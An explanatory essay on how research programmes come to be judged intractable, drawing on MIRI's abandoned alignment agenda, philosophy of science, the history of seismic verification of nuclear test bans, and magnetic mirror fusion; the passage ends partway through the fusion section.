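# How research communities decide a technical safety agenda is intractable

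## What it means to call a research programme intractable

A research programme, or agenda, is a connected set of questions and methods that a team or a whole field pursues over years towards one goal. Sometimes the people who run or fund a programme judge that it will not succeed and that further work on it would be a waste. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend), reached this verdict on its own main project. In a statement published by MIRI (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, said the project had "largely failed". He could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory.

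That uncertainty is common, and the word "intractable" tends to hide it. A person who uses the word may mean any of these:

- This method fails. The team's approach will not reach the goal, whatever other approaches might do.
- No known method works. Nobody has an approach with a fair chance of reaching the goal.
- Success will not come in time, or at a cost anyone will bear.
- Success would not meet the standard required, or would not be worth having. The engineers might deliver all they promised and the customer would still have no use for it.

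Suppose a city wants a sensor that warns of cracks in its dam. Engineers spend five years on microphones fixed to the wall, but the microphones cannot distinguish a growing crack from the hum of the turbines. That is decent evidence that microphones fail on this dam, but no evidence about optical fibre laid along the concrete, which nobody on the team has tried. Suppose the fibre works, but fitting it takes twelve years and the city will replace the dam in ten. Or suppose fitting takes a month and the fibre detects every crack longer than a metre, but a crack of thirty centimetres can bring down the wall.

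A laboratory breakthrough with microphones would answer the objection to microphones but not the objection to fibre. If the city postponed replacing the dam by twenty years, the objection to the fibre's timetable would disappear, even though nobody had learned anything new about fibre. Two engineers could therefore argue for a long time over whether crack detection is "intractable" before noticing that one is referring to the microphones and the other to the ten years.

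### What the evidence can show

Within its assumptions, an impossibility proof is the strongest evidence that a problem is intractable. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that compass and unmarked straightedge cannot trisect every angle, but a construction credited to Archimedes can do it if the straightedge has two marks on it. At most, a proof rules out every method that obeys its assumptions, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It does not show that those assumptions fit the practical problem, or that the practical problem needs the exact result the proof forbids. Engineers can often use an answer that is nearly right, or right in most cases.

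A measured shortfall against a target shows how far one device was from the goal on the day of the test. Repeated measurements give a rate of improvement, which can be used to guess when the device will reach the target. Judging whether the gap can close at all requires a theory of why the device falls short. A test can establish that the fibre misses thirty-centimetre cracks, but somebody first had to decide that thirty centimetres was the length that mattered.

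Repeated failure by capable people is stronger evidence than one team's failure, because it is harder to blame on a lack of skill. In a paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that in ordinary research, colleagues blame a failure on the researcher and leave the theory alone. Their opinion may change after "repeated failure by the most brilliant professionals". Even so, such a record can establish at most that good people could not do the thing with the tools they had. For example, if the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), astronomers had no sign of this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543. Telescopes and measuring techniques became good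 enough to reveal it in 1838.

Missed deadlines are mainly evidence that a programme's forecasts are unreliable. If a programme has spent ten years on a five-year plan, outsiders have reason to discount the next date its managers announce, and the delay can support the claim that success will come too late. But the delay does little to show whether the programme is hopeless or just slow, and a delay caused by a budget cut is not evidence against the method.

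Some programmes also have an opponent, such as a smuggler facing a scanner or a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. If testers find a countermeasure, they have shown that a capable opponent can beat the current method. This still leaves open whether a real opponent would commit the resources needed and accept the risk of a mistake, and whether the designers could respond.

### Working on an idea without believing it

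Even good evidence that an idea is in trouble does not settle whether to keep working on it. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on choosing among programmes, starts from the premise that limited resources can sustain only so many of them, so somebody has to choose. Success to date is a poor test for that choice, since a new programme cannot have had much.

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and most later writers use his distinction. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) explains it, drawing on Laudan's 1977 book. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, as doctors do when they rely on one to judge a drug safe enough to give to a volunteer. To pursue a theory is to work on it, and scientists may reasonably pursue one that deserves less belief than its rivals. For Laudan, acceptance depends on the number and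 importance of the problems a theory has solved, compared with its competitors, while pursuit depends on how fast a research tradition is solving problems. Suppose an old tradition has solved ninety problems and now solves one a year, while a young one has solved ten, of equal importance, and now solves four a year. On Laudan's rules, scientists should accept the old one and pursue the young one.

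*Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) raises several objections to the rule for pursuit, with particular attention to the dispute over cognitive science. Two difficulties with the rule are fairly plain. A rate of progress depends on the years over which one measures it, and a programme in its first year hardly has one. The rule also only ranks rivals, so a field in which every programme is progressing slowly cannot use it to decide whether to stop altogether.

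Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing ahead of another. For both questions, they propose a kind of cost-benefit judgement that weighs what the work might yield, and how likely it is to succeed, against the effort required. Comparing two projects is easy when they require the same effort or offer the same likely gains. Usually they differ in both, and Fischer concedes that general guidelines for comparing one gain in knowledge with another are very limited.

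On this view, a project can be worth doing even if its central idea turns out to be wrong. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it. A programme meant to deliver something usable gains less from a negative result, because a city that learns exactly why its crack sensor cannot work still has no sensor.

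To call a research programme intractable is to make a judgement about whether to keep working on it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who co-edited the volume containing Kuhn's paper, wrote in a footnote to his own chapter that to reject a programme means to decide to cease working on it. People can do that while still believing in the idea. MIRI reported that many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the project they were giving up. People can also defend the decision to start a project after it has failed. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" although it produced essentially nothing. That position is coherent, since a bet is good or bad based on what the bettor knew at the time, but it makes the original decision hard for an outsider to check.

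### Lakatos's test, and how long to wait

Lakatos wanted a test of a programme's whole record. He held that a programme has a hard core of central claims, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from the orbit that Newton's laws imply, for example, Newtonians keep the laws and look for another body that might be pulling on it. Lakatos accepted such adjustments but judged a programme by what they led it to predict. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's favourite example of success was the return of Halley's comet when and where Newton's theory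 predicted. He thought that defenders of Marxism, his favourite example of failure, explained each failed prediction after the event.

Lakatos's test needs some adapting for engineering programmes, which don't mainly aim to predict facts. Most of what is needed can be found in his criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Carnap set out to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory. That problem led to sub-problems, which led to more, and Carnap solved enough of them to appear productive. In Lakatos's view, he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that a programme might drift to a different and more interesting problem, but he objected when it ended up solving only problems it had created for itself. The same objection can be applied to an engineering team by asking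 whether the problems it solved this year were steps towards its goal or repairs to its own method.

In his chapter for the volume he edited with Musgrave, however, Lakatos wrote that degeneration alone is not a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme. The objective reason is a rival that explains the programme's past successes and anticipates new facts. He also wanted young programmes to be sheltered from powerful competitors, and pointed to the kinetic theory of heat, which seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. It is less clear whether he thought people should always wait for a better rival. His remarks on Marxism suggest that he would let them abandon a programme without a replacement.

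Lakatos's own record shows that a programme judged to be degenerating can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme of explaining group differences in tested intelligence by environment was degenerating, at least compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of massive gains in scores between generations. Heredity could not explain them, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. Lakatos's theory allows for comebacks, but the encyclopedia's entry describes this one as "at least a bit embarrassing".

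Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, had already argued that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. The test therefore has practical force only with a time limit, and Lakatos had set none. Any limit would be open to the complaint Lakatos himself had made against hastier critics, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos tried to avoid the problem by saying that his test was for appraising programmes, not for advising anyone. Scientists may stick with a degenerating programme so long as they admit that it is one, and the test does not require grant agencies to stop funding it. Feyerabend thought this conceded his point, and compared the test to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing an answer, and the encyclopedia's entry still treats the question as open.

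Feyerabend seems right that nothing inside the method fixes the date for giving up. In practice, something external sets it, such as a budget or an urgent danger. Stopping for such a reason is not irrational, but a team that runs out of money or time has grounds for saying only that success would not come in time, and no new grounds for saying that the method fails. A team can partly remedy this by stating in advance what would make it give up its position. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) discusses this standard, which Lakatos took from Karl Popper. The team can still pick a bad threshold, but it can't easily move it afterwards without people noticing.

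### Degrees of tractability, and who decides

Most decisions about research are less final than the word "intractable" suggests. Tractability is how much progress one more unit of effort is expected to produce on a problem, and it comes in degrees. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives relative to its importance. A problem can be high on one and low on the other. It may have few researchers because nobody has noticed it, or because many good researchers looked at it and saw nothing useful to do. Telling these cases apart early, with little evidence to go on, is part of what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing problems and approaches that turn out to be worth the effort.

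The researchers working on a programme are usually the first who could call it intractable. They know the details of its failures best, but they have also built careers on the method. If they decide it is intractable, they stop working on it, and the programme ends unless somebody else picks up the idea. If they keep going, it can last a long time. Lakatos thought it very difficult to defeat a programme that talented, imaginative scientists support, even when it was old and its innovations were no longer fruitful.

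An advisory panel has more distance and less power, since it can only recommend. Duerr and Fischer want the judges of a programme's promise to be scientifically competent and to have certain intellectual and moral qualities, which is roughly what one would hope for in a panel. A funder can end the work outright, but it decides by asking what else the money could do, so a programme can lose its grant to a better bid without anyone finding that it could never work. The answer can differ between judges. Fischer notes that the cost of an experiment to the head of a laboratory depends on the equipment already there, so a project that looks cheap to one laboratory may look extravagant to an agency that would have to build everything from scratch.

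Governments often have the further power of setting the standard for success. A ministry can make an adequate method inadequate, or the reverse, by changing how small a treaty violation inspectors must be able to detect, even if no one has taken a new measurement.

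## Detecting underground nuclear tests, 1958 to the present

A ban on nuclear tests first became a serious proposal because of fallout. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the men aboard, and by 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban. The Americans wanted to be sure nobody could cheat. If a tester buries a bomb deep enough to trap its radioactive debris, distant instruments can detect only the shaking of the ground, so seismologists would have to pick out a small explosion from thousands of earthquakes each year. In 1963 the prevailing view in Washington was that they could not do this well enough, and the three powers signed a treaty that left out underground tests. By the early 1970s, research had overturned most of the reasoning behind that view.

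### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the delegates had records from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

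They also had only one accepted way to tell a bomb from an earthquake, a test seismologists call first motion. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, should move the ground upwards at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement should be upwards at some stations and downwards at others.

The size of the network depended on how small a bomb it had to identify. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons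 or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated would number 20 a year and the Americans 100.

The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. It did not settle who would decide when to inspect, and the Soviets wanted a veto. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion, and wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

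### Hardtack II and the big hole

In October 1958, shortly before the treaty negotiations opened, the United States fired several more underground shots in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. Two of them, Blanca (about 20 kilotons) and Logan (5 kilotons), supplied the best seismic data. American seismologists concluded from these data that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a 5-kiloton bomb shakes the ground less than expected, many more earthquakes resemble it. The new records also showed that first motion was harder to read than the experts had assumed.

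In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that Penney's network would reach its 90% mark at about 20 kilotons rather than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

The two sides sent scientists back to Geneva in November 1959 to discuss the new data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth (1998), uses the verbatim records of these meetings to show how much the scientists disagreed. From the same handful of explosions, the Americans derived a seismic magnitude of 3.65 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons, and the Soviets derived 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For one kiloton the two formulas differ by about half a unit, and each unit of magnitude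 means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets concluded that 3,000 were.

Much of the gap came from a choice about which data to trust. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. Barth found that each scientist ended up siding with his own country, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban. Both sides' figures had some merit. A formula for the Nevada site published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly midway between them. But a 1992 formula for the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, higher than even the Soviets had argued.

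The other, more alarming American argument in 1959 was that a country could cheat by muffling a bomb. Albert Latter, Richard's brother and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out how. When a bomb explodes in close contact with rock, much of its energy goes into melting and crushing the rock, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a big enough underground cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back, and the wave that escapes is much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb.

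Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory in Geneva alongside Latter. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They attacked it and never accepted that anyone could make it work in practice.

A panel under Lloyd Berkner, which the White House had asked to examine both problems, was less pessimistic. In March 1959 it reported that decoupling would probably reduce a bomb's apparent yield about tenfold. It also listed improvements that nobody had yet tried on any scale: a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten, instruments in deep boreholes, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. The panel thought these stations could identify 98% of one-kiloton events.

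### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

Events that the network could not explain required on-site inspections, and much of the diplomacy from 1960 to 1963 was about how many to allow each year. The United States first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. By the winter of 1962–63, after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 and Khrushchev was offering 2 to 3.

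New data made it easier for the United States to relax its position. Earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Better records lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and by August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified.

Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States set off Gnome, a 3-kiloton device, about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have classed it as an earthquake under the rules the Soviets had proposed. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the proposed system would detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite but only down to 20 kilotons in loose sediment, and that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200.

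By then a comprehensive ban seemed unlikely to win the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate, even if the two leaders had agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification system because each country could watch for such tests from outside the other's borders. To win the support of the military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by five states and India over the next three decades, about one a week.

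In October 1964, Kennedy's former science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, Herbert York, published an article in *Scientific American* about nuclear testing and security. They wrote that both sides faced steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security, and that this dilemma had "no technical solution". They urged governments to extend the ban to underground tests. Their judgement was separate from the one about seismology. They did not doubt that engineers could build better weapons, but they thought that these weapons would not make either side more secure, and that looking only to science and technology for an answer would make things worse.

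### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The first-motion test never became reliable. P-waves often emerge gradually from the background noise, so a seismologist can't tell from the trace whether the first motion was up or down. Seismologists replaced the test with methods that use the event's location and more than one kind of wave.

Seismologists can distinguish most earthquakes from nuclear tests by their depth and location. Nobody can drill a hole 30 kilometres deep, so an event below that depth is natural, and an event far out at sea with no matching sound waves in the water is very unlikely to be a bomb. Lynn Sykes and colleagues at Columbia University later estimated that depth and location alone could identify about 90% of the world's seismic events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes.

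For the remaining events, seismologists compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures waves that travel through the earth's interior, usually at around one cycle per second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that spread along the surface and take about 20 seconds per cycle. An earthquake slips over a larger area and lasts longer than an explosion of the same mb, so it produces stronger surface waves. One underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. In a 1971 study of events in Nevada, surface waves from earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions of the same mb, and the two groups remained distinguishable down to below magnitude 4.

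James Brune and colleagues published evidence of this difference in 1963, based on a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. The evidence came too late to influence that year's treaty.

### What research changed

The failure in Geneva led the government to fund the research. The Berkner Panel had recommended about $18 million a year for seismology, plus money for test explosions, at a time when the whole field in the United States received about $0.7 million a year. The government agreed and spent the money through Vela Uniform, the part of the Defense Department's Project Vela that dealt with underground tests. According to Barth, funding rose more than thirtyfold.

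Vela Uniform paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, which also supplied some of the evidence for plate tectonics. Researchers found that putting a seismometer in a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. They also learned that a formula from one test site can be badly wrong at another, because rocks differ in how well they pick up and carry seismic waves.

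This research showed that Romney's 1959 testimony had been much too pessimistic. Romney had counted 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, but the later figure was about 7,500. He had also taken magnitude 4.75 to mean a bomb of about 19 kilotons, but it meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union and China had approximately zero earthquakes a year that seismologists could not distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the capability the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They think the network would have done about ten times better than that if governments had built it.

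The improvement did not end the political argument. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded that limit. The difference between test sites was central to the dispute. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to roughly 470 kilotons. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes, who disputed the official estimates, recalled resistance from "exceedingly conservative people" in the Pentagon's research agency. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the talks on the limit showed how people can misuse technical arguments, in this case to keep testing going.

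In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that let American seismologists record on Soviet soil, something diplomats had failed to arrange for almost thirty years. Recording began that summer near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The stations mattered more as a precedent than for any single measurement, because the Soviet government had for decades treated in-country monitoring as cover for espionage. *Listening for the bomb* is a book-length study of how the US government responded to the project. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that the power of a seismic network depends heavily on what a treaty lets the monitors do.

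### Decoupling put to the test

Vela's planners also wanted to test decoupling with a nuclear explosion. In 1962 they expected to spend a year and $3.2 million preparing a cavity for a 100-tonne shot. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig. They instead used a cavity that a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon had opened in a Mississippi salt dome in 1964, and in 1966 they set off a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, inside it.

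Sterling's signal was about 72 times weaker than that of a similar bomb in contact with the salt. Decoupling worked, but the reduction was smaller than Latter's figure of 300 and the 125 that a computer model had predicted just before the shot. In 1976, Soviet engineers exploded a larger bomb, of 8 to 10 kilotons, in a salt cavity 74 metres across at Azgir in Kazakhstan. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review for the US National Academies, the cavity was too small for the bomb and weakened the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had given a factor of 50 to 65.

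Sources disagree about whether anyone outside the Soviet Union noticed the Azgir test. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, cites it as a successful use of decoupling that was hidden from foreign seismologists. The National Research Council describes good recordings of the test from across Europe and Asia and as far away as Canada, and gives its magnitude as 4.06. The Council's account is more convincing because it includes a measured magnitude.

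A worked example shows how much decoupling could help a cheat today. The 1992 formula for Semipalatinsk, where the rock is hard, is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For a 5-kiloton test, log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.52, or about 5.0. Decoupling that weakens the wave by a factor of 70 subtracts log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, which leaves a magnitude of about 3.1. (Some writers divide the yield by 70 instead, which gives 3.6.) The head of the CTBTO, the international organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network, put the network's current threshold at about 500 tonnes (CTBTO, 2026), which is magnitude 4.2 on the same formula. An ordinary 5-kiloton test is therefore well above the threshold, and the decoupled test is about one magnitude unit below it.

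The cheat might still be caught. The factor of 70 comes from salt, and in hard rock the best estimate is 20 to 40, which would leave a magnitude of 3.4 to 3.7. In some places, the network can also detect explosions far smaller than the general threshold of 500 tonnes. The National Research Council judged that it could detect a 15-tonne explosion at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies, which nearby stations can record. For a 10-kiloton test, the factor falls from 70 to about 15 at ten cycles per second.

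Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion, even in salt, also requires digging a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and 900 metres underground. The builders would have to keep the work secret, contain the radioactive gas, and rely on models that had been wrong about both the Sterling and Azgir tests. The Council's seismologists concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons.

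### The 1996 treaty and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Its International Monitoring System includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. It supplies the data, but each country decides whether an event was a nuclear test.

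In 2002 a National Academies committee concluded that the finished network would detect and identify explosions of one kiloton or more in any environment if nobody tried to hide them. It would detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tonnes, but proving that one below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an inspection. The committee found only two plausible ways to cheat, decoupling and hiding a test among the large chemical blasts at a mine, and thought both would be difficult. The National Research Council review of 2012 found that cheating had since become even harder. The network had grown from three certified stations in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011, and the United States had its own classified systems, which were better.

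The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Until they do, no country can request the on-site inspections that negotiators began arguing over in 1958.

### Very small tests and the event of June 2020

The sceptics' best argument has always been about tests too small for any network to detect. In the 1980s Livermore researchers wrote in *Seismic verification of underground explosions* that a verifiable comprehensive ban was "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could give absolute assurance that nobody had set off a very small bomb. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a Livermore paper in *Science*, argued more narrowly that even large networks inside a country could not identify every explosion, and added that the level of risk a nation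 should accept was a political and military judgement.

The sceptics are right that no network can verify a ban down to zero. Whether this matters depends on how much a cheat could gain from a test below the detection threshold. Under the American standard of "effective verification", monitors have to catch a violation before it becomes militarily significant. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze thought the Soviets could study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below the detection limits of the system then on offer, which were 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the volcanic rock of the Nevada site. The limit is lower now, but the argument continues. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises the 2012 review's view that tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and a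 kiloton could help a country improve its designs. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, were among the defence experts who still had doubts after that review. Foster, who directed Livermore in 1963, had urged the Senate to reject even the limited treaty.

Recent accusations have made the question more pressing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing late in 2025, which both deny. Trump also said that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis". In February 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to conceal its testing, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said that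 a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded the event at magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (OPB, 2026) quotes Yeaw as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation groundless.

Applying the Semipalatinsk formula to so small an event at another site gives only a rough estimate of its size. Magnitude 2.75 would mean about 5 tonnes if the bomb was in contact with the rock. If the explosion was decoupled in hard rock, it would mean between 100 and 700 tonnes, depending on whether one applies the decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to the yield or to the wave. The signal therefore fits the American account, but it also fits a small earthquake. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the signal's compressional waves were strong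 relative to its shear waves, as expected of an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The CTBTO reported two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below its threshold, and said its data could not establish their cause. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from the CTBTO's network, using the waves of past events as templates for finding weaker ones nearby, and found 30 candidate events in the wider region, most of them at times of day that suggested mining. The standard catalogue for the area is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so many small events go unlisted. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no significant change around the test tunnels between March and late June 2020, which neither supports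 nor disproves the charge.

The public evidence does not settle the question. Inspectors might have settled it in 2020, but PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that the passage of time and the lack of inspections make it hard to resolve for either side. Research continues, and on 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests.

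### What the evidence of 1958 to 1963 supported

"Intractable" can stand for four claims, and the evidence of those years best supported the claim that a particular method fails. Seismologists could not rely on first motion to identify small explosions, and Hardtack II had given them good reason to doubt it. The evidence gave weaker support to the claim that the planned network would fall short of the standard Washington had set. That conclusion followed from the numbers available in 1959, but the most important of those numbers were wrong, and seismologists could not measure what risk the Senate would accept. Nothing in the record showed that success would come too late or cost too much, or that no method could work. The Berkner Panel had already listed several promising methods in March 1959, when seismologists had hardly begun to look.

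## The magnetic mirror approach to fusion, closed in 1986 and later revived

When the first-motion test for underground explosions proved unreliable, the American government paid for more seismology. But it shut down the largest magnetic mirror ever built before anyone had run an experiment in it. The machine was designed to hold the fuel of a fusion reactor, and the Department of Energy dedicated it and closed it on the same day, 21 February 1986. Researchers have since revived the approach with new magnets and private money.

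### Fuel, confinement and gain

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. According to *A Fusion First* (Sutherland, 2026), the neutrons carry 80% of the energy and the alpha particles 20%. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they escape through the magnetic field, and a power plant would use them to heat a surrounding blanket. Alpha particles are charged, so the field can hold them inside long enough to heat the fuel.

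Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei (ions) and electrons. Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 12 million degrees. A magnetic field can hold a plasma away from the walls because a charged particle spirals around a field line and rarely drifts across it. But the particle moves freely along the line, so the design has to limit escape from the ends. The tokamak, the doughnut-shaped device that has been the leading design since about 1969, bends the lines into a ring. A magnetic mirror leaves the ends open and makes the field stronger there.

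A reactor has to keep its plasma hot and dense long enough for a useful share of the fuel to fuse. The usual measure of success is the fusion gain, Q, the fusion power produced divided by the heating power put into the plasma. Breakeven is Q = 1. At Q = 5, the alpha particles, which carry a fifth of the fusion energy, heat the plasma as much as the external equipment does. A power plant needs a gain well above 1 because it loses energy in making electricity and in running its heaters.

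### How a mirror traps particles, and why it leaks

Suppose a particle at the middle of the machine, where the field is weakest, moves with speed v at an angle θ to the field line. Its speed across the line is v sin θ. As the particle moves into a stronger field, the square of this speed grows in proportion to the field. A magnetic field does no work on a particle, so the total speed stays the same and the speed along the line must fall. If the speed along the line reaches zero before the particle gets to where the field is strongest, the particle turns back.

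The mirror ratio, R, is the strongest field divided by the weakest. At the strongest point, the square of the sideways speed would have to be R v² sin²θ, which cannot exceed v². A particle therefore escapes if sin²θ is less than 1/R, and the boundary is

sin²θ = 1/R

Directions inside this boundary form a cone around the field line at each end, which physicists call the loss cone. For R = 10, sin θ is 0.316 and θ is about 18 degrees. If the particles start out moving equally in all directions, the trapped fraction is cos θ, or √(1 − 1/R), which is about 95% for R = 10.

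Losing 5% of the particles once would not matter much. The trouble is that the other 95% keep deflecting each other. Each deflection changes a particle's direction slightly, and sooner or later the particle wanders into the loss cone and leaves. Fusion needs collisions too, but ions deflect each other far more often than they fuse. In *Magnetic Mirrors*, a tutorial by Cary Forest (2026), a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also works with the mirror company Realta Fusion, there is a simple estimate of the result:

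Q ≈ 1.3 × √(E / 100 keV) × log₁₀ R

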